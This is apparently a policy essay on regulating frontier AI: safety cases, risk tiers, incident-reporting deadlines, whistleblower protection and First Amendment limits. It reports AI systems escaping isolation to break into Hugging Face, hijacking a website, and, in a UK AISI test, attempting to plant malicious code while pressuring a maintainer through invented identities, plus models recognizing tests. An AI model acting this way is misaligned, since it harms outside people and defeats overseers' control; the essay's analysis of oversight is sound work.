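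Developers can reasonably object that a regulator could always ask for more evidence. The law would therefore have to define how safe a project must be, set a deadline for the regulator's decision, and require the regulator to explain any refusal.

California's SB 53 puts a lighter burden on companies. Ziosi describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Under this approach, weak evidence may embarrass a company but doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

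### Three arguments for an AI model

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. The evidence comes from capability tests, and the main reasons to doubt it are that the testers may have given the model poor tools or that the model may have deliberately done badly. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show what they can't do.

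A developer whose model has the ability to cause harm can argue that safeguards would prevent it. These might include filters on dangerous requests, checks on who the customers are, isolation from the internet, and monitoring. The developer needs evidence that the safeguards work and that they are switched on everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, a total of 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the filters would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was to assume that all the chats passed through them.

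The hardest argument to support is that developers can trust the model not to misuse its abilities. The evidence for it is how the model behaves in tests and ordinary work, but that evidence is weaker because some models recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI does not rely on this argument while it is still training a model. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) quotes the company's view that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) cannot yet prevent harm on its own.

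In practice, developers combine all three. Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August report on eight numbered claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company's precautions would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also listed the argument's limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

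Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they can support the stronger claim if they are independent. But two of them, experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, may not be. If the earlier models also behaved better when they noticed a test, the same mistake would affect both.

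### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI began moving toward safety cases after a failure in July 2026, when one of its models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

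OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Staff then use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment there, so it first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. If the evidence falls short, the company says it may stop training or cancel a release.

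The stages match the rule that a safety case holds only for a stated use. Their weakness is that OpenAI reviews itself. The company's safety advisory group may check a decision, and a board committee oversees the process, but no outsider has to agree.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed a series of shared capability limits, with all developers showing adequate safeguards at each one before going further. A regulator would most need to know what the first limit is and what evidence a developer would need to pass it, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left both open.

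### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a series of safety cases that outsiders have examined. It first released a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, along with a review by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Fuller reports followed in February and August 2026.

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and leading framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no." It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was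 right would have approved a bad safety case, and the next case with such poor evidence might have a false conclusion.

The August report raised a harder problem. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one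 of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate was so close to the threshold that neither side could prove its position, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. That burden should be on the developer, because an early warning is supposed to come early. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

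Readers cannot repeat METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR itself could compare the public wording with the private numbers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published the same day, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in the reasoning, but they can't easily discover evidence that the writers left out.

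### Safety on paper

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the job as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

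Safety engineers call this "paper safety," and AI developers have even stronger reasons to produce it. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to release it, and the people writing the safety case know which conclusion their employer hopes for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases distort thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and blames the problem on AI researchers who write the argument only after the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made from the beginning, and a few test flights without a crash could not replace those choices.

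The most obvious remedy is therefore for the developer to open a hazard log before training begins. The log would be a running list of dangers and what the company has done about each. The regulator could then see whether the company had resolved a danger or just deleted it from the list.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that the people operating the equipment could understand, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of reassurance. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Much of the benefit is available without the new name if a separate team that gains nothing from the release has to write the strongest argument against releasing the system. The developer could also state before testing which results would make it withdraw the case, because the tests have no bearing on that decision if no result would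 change it.

Anthropic's reports are better than paper safety at its worst. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a skeptic of such reports but came to value them because the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. One good example is the gap in the filters, which also led Anthropic to revise its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. But a company can stop volunteering bad news, and a regulator would have to design its reviews for companies less willing to disclose it.

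### Two ways to sort a project wrongly

A regulator could not review a full safety case for every AI project in the country, so it would sort projects into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties, and demand safety cases only in the strictest tier. The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers by compute and money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead sorts models by capability. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

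The regulator can mistakenly put a harmless project in the strict tier, which wastes money and delays useful work, or a dangerous one in the light tier, where nobody examines it. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and a quick screening test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test would catch 9 dangerous projects, miss 1, and flag about 50 harmless ones. Although the test is fairly good, around 85% of the projects in the strict tier would be harmless, and the companies running them would have a legitimate complaint.

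Whether to supervise a project strictly depends on the cost of supervision, the harm it would prevent, and the chance that the project is dangerous. If strict supervision costs $5 million per project and prevents an average of $2 billion in harm when the project is dangerous, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 400. A flagged project has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should supervise it strictly. An unflagged project has a chance of about 1 in 940, so the regulator should not. But if supervision prevented $10 billion in harm per dangerous project, the cutoff would fall to 1 in 2,000, and the regulator should strictly supervise all 1,000 projects.

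The two errors also differ in how easily the regulator can discover them. A company wrongly placed in a high-risk tier will complain to its member of Congress, but a dangerous project that nobody examines produces no complaint until something goes wrong. A regulator that responds only to complaints will therefore gradually become too lenient. Random checks help only a little, since a sample of 50 of the 941 unflagged projects would have about a 5% chance of including the dangerous one. Checking the projects that came closest to being flagged would probably work better.

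When the evidence is unclear, the stricter tier is a sensible default. OpenAI has sometimes worked this way. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that in August 2026 the company slowed work on Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. This default delays a frontier developer somewhat, but a small company might not survive the delay, so the regulator should be able to settle doubtful cases quickly.

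### When a project should change tier

A risk tier is a judgment about a project at one moment. Certain changes, called reclassification triggers, oblige the developer to have the project assessed again.

New tools are the easiest change to overlook because the model itself stays the same. A model that answers questions about network security becomes much more dangerous once it can open a terminal and log in to other computers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires an update if new integrations raise a model's risk or if the model's capabilities change materially.

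Further training can also trigger a new assessment, and the rule has to say how much training is enough. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective training compute doubled. If each addition counted separately, a developer could avoid a doubling rule by adding 10% at a time, even though eight such additions more than double the total (1.1^8 is about 2.1). The regulator should therefore count all the compute added since the last full assessment. Better training methods can make a model more capable with little added compute, so testing on a fixed schedule is also useful. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically plan to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

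Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the filters and run the model where no one monitors it, so the developer can no longer argue that its safeguards will hold. It has to show instead that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after someone has retrained it. The developer has to do this assessment before publication because no one can recall the weights afterward.

A developer may also start using a model internally for AI research, where it can work on the company's code and security for months without any release to alert the regulator. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in its July break-in, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how the company paused frontier training afterward. Companies' own rules only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance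 Framework*, from May 2026, covers it only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Outside scrutiny has begun. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use themselves, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The tiers also need revising. By August 2026, OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company had written most of it less than three years earlier.

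### Six invented projects

Suppose a law has a light tier, in which developers register and report incidents, and a strict tier, in which they also need a safety case. A compute rule applies the strict tier to any model above 10^26 operations. A spending rule applies it to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on AI development in three years. A capability rule applies it to any model that crosses a threshold in hacking, biology or AI research. The last column gives the tier a competent reviewer might choose after reading a safety case.

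| Project | Compute | Spending | Capability tests | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model: 7 × 10^25 operations, developer spent $20 billion | Light | Strict | Strict: it can take over a network | Strict: everything depends on safeguards |
| Biology model trained on virus genomes: 10^22 operations, $400,000 | Light | Light | Strict, but only on a specialized test | Strict: it could help design a virus |
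| Research agent for staff only: 3 × 10^25 operations, $3 billion | Light | Strict | Strict: it runs AI experiments for days | Strict: everything depends on isolation and monitoring |
| Weather model: 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | Strict | Light | Light | Light: it can only produce forecasts |
| Start-up answering tax questions with a licensed frontier model: no training, $3 million | Light | Light | Strict, because of the licensed model | Light: the supplier's safeguards cover this use |
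| Distilled model with public weights: 2 × 10^24 operations, $30 million | Light | Light | Strict: it kept much of the original's hacking skill | Strict: users can remove the safeguards |

These are deliberately hard cases. All four methods would probably agree on easier ones, such as a chatbot trained with 10^27 operations or a shop's product recommender. On these cases, the compute rule agrees with the safety case only on the start-up. It puts the weather model in the strict tier, a mistake the FRONTIER Act would avoid because it covers only general-purpose models.

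Sorting by spending does better and classifies four of the six projects correctly. It misses the biology model and the distilled model, which are dangerous but cheap. Capability tests identify both if the evaluator chooses the right test. Standard questions in English, for example, would reveal nothing about a model that reads and writes only genetic sequences.

The capability tests give the wrong result for the start-up because they assess the licensed model but not how the company uses it. The start-up only sends tax questions to a supplier that filters requests and watches for misuse, so its safety case could be a page long and refer to the supplier's. A one-page case would no longer be enough if the start-up gave the model access to its customers' bank accounts. The supplier's safety case might not cover that use, so adding this access should trigger another assessment.

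The safety case gives the best answer in all six rows because I assumed a competent reviewer and an honest developer. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, so a regulator can't use it as the first filter. The regulator would have to start with facts that are easy to check, such as compute and spending, use them to choose which models to test, and ask for a safety case when it finds a dangerous ability.

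If compute and spending were the only first filter, the biology model and the distilled model would never be tested. The registration form could also ask whether the developer trained the model on virus genomes or on another model's outputs, whether it will publish the weights, and whether the model will do AI research. An honest developer could answer in minutes, and a "yes" would lead to a test rather than automatically to the strict tier.

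### Exempting low-risk projects quickly

A laboratory building a weather model should not have to wait months for permission. A fast exemption would let it submit a short declaration of the model's inputs, outputs and available tools, and the regulator would have, say, ten working days to object. For general-purpose models that are well behind the frontier, the declaration could include a few cheap tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of such models, similarly begins with low-cost preliminary evaluations and reserves more demanding ones for models that cross a threshold.

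The easiest way to abuse an exemption is to describe a model only by its intended use. For example, a company could declare a "customer service assistant" that is also very good at hacking. The declaration should cover what the model can do, and an executive should sign it and be liable for false statements. A company could also obtain an exemption for a weak version and then replace it with a stronger one, or split one project among several affiliates so that each part looks harmless. The regulator can limit these abuses by tying each exemption to a specific version, assessing affiliates' projects together and ending the exemption whenever a reclassification trigger occurs.

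Companies could also exploit the deadline. Suppose ten reviewers can each check two declarations a week, and 1,000 arrive at once. The reviewers would finish about 40 within the ten working days. If unreviewed projects were approved automatically at the deadline, the other 960 would be exempt without anyone reading their declarations, so a company with a doubtful project would have an incentive to apply in the busiest week of the year. If they were instead refused until someone reviewed them, the last harmless project would wait almost a year.

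A reasonable compromise is to exempt a project provisionally if the regulator does not respond to its declaration, and to let the regulator withdraw the exemption once it reads the declaration. That works for a weather model or a tax assistant because the developer can switch it off. It would not work for a model whose developer wants to publish the weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. These projects should have to wait for an answer, as should biological design models and agents that do AI research. An exempt developer should still have to report serious incidents, because an incident may be the first sign that the regulator put the project in the wrong tier.

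## Reports, incident notices and whistleblowers

When a regulator has misjudged a project, the developer is usually the first to know and often has good reasons to keep quiet. Reporting an escaped model can lead to an investigation, bad press and a delayed release, while staying silent has no consequences unless somebody else finds out. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May 2026, in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

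When reporting is voluntary, a regulator can't infer much from a developer's silence. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in any quarter, and half of the affected developers report it. A developer that reports nothing still has an 11% chance of having had an incident (0.1 / 0.9). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report reduces this disadvantage, because competitors have to report too.

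A regulator can get information in four main ways. Companies can make routine disclosures, such as a report on each new model, and send incident notices when something goes wrong. They can also submit confidential summaries of risks that they can't safely describe publicly, especially risks from models that only their own staff use. Employees can send tips about problems that their company wants to hide.

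### Reporting duties in the July FRONTIER Act

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer would have to register with the Under Secretary every year. It would list its offices, three contact people and its main owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held company or at least 50% of a publicly traded one. The regulator would learn nothing about the developer's models from the registration, but would know whom to call in an emergency.

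The public report on each new or substantially modified model must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the company carried out under its published safety framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so its report might not include a risk assessment.

A report due at deployment doesn't cover a model that is used only inside the company. For these models, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule they agree on. A company that gave its engineers a new model the day after filing could therefore wait almost three months to report it. The bill also sets no minimum standard for the assessment behind the summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that when companies must report their results but the law sets no such minimum, they have an incentive to assess risks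 less rigorously or not at all.

Incident notices would be due much sooner, within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The notice would go to the Under Secretary. For example, monitoring software might flag a strange file transfer on Monday, an engineer might conclude on Wednesday that a model was stealing its own weights, and the company's lawyers might agree the following Monday. The notice would be due on Saturday, three days after the engineer's conclusion. But a company that never read its monitoring alerts might never form a reasonable belief, so the rule works only if companies also have to investigate.

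If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour clause, which mentions only law enforcement. Read literally, this might mean that a company must report the most urgent incidents to law enforcement but not to the AI regulator, though the drafters probably wanted it to report to both.

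In its published documents, a developer could redact trade secrets, details of its safeguards, and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the unredacted documents.

The bill's general ban on knowingly false or misleading statements excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it covers only the model reports, not incident notices or the summaries of internal risk. Federal law partly fills this gap by making it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about something material. But prosecutors would have to prove the lie beyond a reasonable doubt, and it would be simpler to extend the bill's own ban to everything a developer sends the regulator.

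### Deadlines in the states

State deadlines matter because no federal duty exists yet. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger (McGuireWoods, 2025). New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours of the developer reasonably believing that an incident has occurred (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Illinois sets the same deadline (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

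| Law or bill | Usual deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent | Who receives the notice | Specific whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours | State agency and attorney general | Yes |
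| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Commerce Department | No |

A competing House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days for reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the bill would also cover dangerous capabilities and require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

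A short deadline helps potential victims protect themselves, but the first notice will contain little explanation. After the UK's AISI discovered in July 2026 that models it was testing had acted against real people, it contained the problem within about an hour, but it didn't publish its analysis of why the main model had done so until October 23. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company busy containing an incident could first send a simple notice and later a thorough report. The July text lets a developer amend its notice but doesn't require a final report. The Under Secretary could, however, issue regulations requiring more information.

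### California's first test

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that around 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about the hack from the two companies.

Arnold and Llerena show that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of the categories require someone to have been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may have met each of these conditions, but the company could dispute every one. The company would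 also have to decide whether they were met before telling the government anything, although the government needs the report to make that judgment.

The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader because loss of control and theft of model weights count even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI could hardly argue that it still controlled its agents once they had escaped onto the internet.

People outside the state government can't easily tell how well SB 53 works for other incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official reporting page, invites confidential reports from developers and the public, but the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible State Assembly committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

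OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face hack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the hack, which injured nobody. But Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents.

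### Would Anthropic have had to report the UK test?

The UK test is a harder case than the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, a model did something harmful on the live internet that nobody had asked it to do. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

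Anthropic hasn't said whether Mythos 5 is among its 2026 models that fall below the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold. If it is, the company would not have to file a report, no matter what the model did.

If Mythos 5 is above the threshold, the event still has to fit one of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft or modification.** Nothing of the sort happened.
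- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** AISI found no harm, so this doesn't apply.
- **Deceiving the developer.** Mythos 5 deceived strangers, but the bill covers only deception against the model's own developer. This condition therefore fails, even though the test wasn't designed to elicit deception and the behavior arguably showed increased risk.
- **Loss of control.** The bill doesn't define this term, and the event could fit it.

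The argument for loss of control is that the model pursued real people for up to three days before AISI noticed. On the other hand, the model never left its sandbox, AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic could also point out that AISI was in charge of the model at the time. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading the control of its developer or a user, but its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't specify whose control matters.

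A cautious company would report the event, but one that wanted to avoid reporting it would have a credible legal argument. Anthropic's 72-hour reporting period would start only when it learned what had happened. The 24-hour rule would not apply because nobody faced an imminent risk of death or injury. AISI isn't a developer, so it would have no duty to report, although it could use the channel the bill opens to the public. Under the three state laws, Anthropic would almost certainly not have to report the event, because those laws cover loss of control only if it injures or kills someone.

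### What a near-miss rule would add

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A near-miss rule might require a report whenever a frontier model attempts, without being instructed to, a seriously harmful action against real people or systems outside the developer's or evaluator's control. It would cover the UK test because an attempt is enough, and nobody would have to decide whether the model was out of control or had deceived the right person. It would also cover the Hugging Face attack. The rule could also require developers' contracts with outside evaluators to say that the evaluators must promptly notify the developer of any such event.

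These reports would be most useful when luck prevented the harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code. A regulator that heard only about successful attacks would learn of the same weakness much later.

Near misses are also more common than disasters, so a change in their number is easier to detect. Suppose the industry has 40 near misses a year and one disaster for every 200 near misses, or one every five years. If the danger doubled, the regulator would expect 20 near misses in the next quarter instead of 10. If nothing had changed, a count of 20 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Noticing the same change by counting disasters could take decades. The regulator would still have to check whether models had become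 more dangerous or companies were reporting more honestly.

The main objection is that a loose rule would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. Anthropic's filter for unauthorized internet access, for example, picked out 9.2 million records that contained only four serious incidents. A duty to report all suspicious behavior would produce mostly noise, but limiting it to attempts against real outsiders would probably keep the number of reports manageable. Companies could report smaller safeguard failures in a quarterly batch.

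### Candor and punishment

A company that expects to be punished for what it reports will report as little as possible. Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

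The Federal Aviation Administration started a confidential reporting program in 1975. But pilots had reason to distrust the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still report accidents to the government.

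The July FRONTIER Act has no such separation. The Under Secretary who receives an incident notice also administers the rules, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive the same notices and sue over violations. An incident isn't itself a violation, but a full account of one might reveal that the company broke its own framework, so the company's lawyers would want to review every sentence of the notice. The bill also doesn't explicitly exempt incident notices from the Freedom of Information Act, though it does exempt IVOs' reports. Companies would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general protection for confidential business information, whereas the California Legislature exempted reports under SB 53 from the state's public-records law.

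Aviation's reporting system would need some changes to work for AI. A pilot is one of many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. Companies also have more resources than pilots and more to gain from abusing immunity. If reporting gave full immunity, a company could knowingly take a dangerous shortcut and then report the result to escape responsibility.

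A narrower protection would work better. The regulator could promise not to fine a company over a near miss that it reported promptly and completely, unless the company had acted deliberately or recklessly. It could still order the company to fix the problem, and punish it for hiding a problem. A body without enforcement powers could collect the reports and publish the lessons. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal that might create such a body, as long as Congress kept the board separate from the officials who impose penalties.

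### Employees who report their own company

Employees can tell a regulator what their company leaves out of its reports, but they risk losing their jobs and sometimes more. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Securities law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that their company misled investors, but many safety problems have nothing to do with investors. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have filled much of this gap. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or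 operating AI. The drafters borrowed from a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

If the June draft's clause were combined with the July text's duty to follow a framework, it would protect an engineer who reported that her company had broken its framework by giving staff an untested model. Under the July text alone, she could file a confidential report as a member of the public if the model caused a critical safety incident, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but is not required to review reports from the public. Employees' reports should get the same guaranteed review as their employers'.

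California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who simply used the untested model might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected legal violation, but not if she reported a danger that was legal.

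In Illinois, developers may not use policies or contracts to stop covered employees from reporting violations, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's AI law has no comparable protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the lack of whistleblower protection and New York's registration system among the main differences from California's law.

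A federal whistleblower law should cover contractors as well as employees, because contractors often test and monitor models. It should also protect reports of serious dangers that break no rule, since the rules will often be out of date. Companies can fairly object that a protected tip might expose trade secrets or rest on a misunderstanding. The law could meet most of that objection by protecting only reports that are based on a reasonable belief and made confidentially to the regulator or inside the company.

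### The 2023 reports under the Defense Production Act

The federal government has required reports from AI developers before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

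In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. Critics argued that Congress had written the law to secure military supplies, not to supervise civilian software. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. A president can start collecting such reports without a new statute, but the next president can end the program in a day.

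### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer might therefore argue that Congress can't force it to publish opinions about the dangers of its products. Three court cases are especially relevant.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose certain costs in their advertisements. Under the decision's fairly lenient test, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

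The Court limited that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the easier test didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own and abortion was a controversial topic. It said it was not questioning long-standing health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

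*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI regulation. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A federal appeals court found that this requirement forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. It applied the strictest constitutional test and found that the requirement would probably fail it.

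An incident notice should survive a challenge under these precedents. It records when something happened, what the model did and whether the company was using the model internally. These are facts about the company's own product, much like those in the accident reports that airlines have filed for decades. The notice goes to the regulator in confidence, so the company doesn't have to deliver a message to the public.

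Confidentiality doesn't fully remove the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the state on request. The state had to keep the assessments confidential, but the court still objected to making companies give opinions about harmful speech. A developer could make a similar argument about quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. The government could reply that these summaries concern cyberattacks, weapons and escaped models, not whether lawful speech is harmful. That difference is important, but the Supreme Court has not decided a similar case.

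Published risk assessments are more open to legal challenge than incident notices because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring only facts where facts are enough. It could require a developer to list the tests it ran, their results, the thresholds it had set in advance and any departures from its framework, without making it declare publicly whether its model is catastrophically dangerous. This would also be more useful to a regulator, because test results are easier to check than opinions.

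## Inspectors, auditors and independent verifiers

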